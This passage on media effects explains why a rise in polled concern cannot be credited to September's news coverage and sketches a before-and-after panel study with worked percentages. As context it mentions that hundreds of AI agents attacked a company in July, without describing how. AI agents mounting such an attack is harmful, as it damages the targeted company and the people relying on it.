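Even if a pollster had asked the same question on 1 September and 1 October, a rise in concern would not prove that the coverage caused it. People may have reacted to the events themselves. Hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company in July, and even a calm, accurate report of that would worry many readers. As with McCombs and Shaw's voters, worried audiences might also have influenced editors. Opinion can also change before the coverage starts. If Quinnipiac had asked about jobs only in April 2025 and October 2026, a reader might have attributed to September's headlines a rise that had happened by March 2026.

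Researchers could get closer to an answer by interviewing the same people before and after a surge in coverage and recording which news they had seen. If concern rose from 45% to 55% among people who followed the coverage, and from 45% to 52% among those who didn't, the coverage could account for three points of the first group's ten-point rise. That estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, which is doubtful when people choose their own news. It would also miss any effect on people who heard about the stories from friends.
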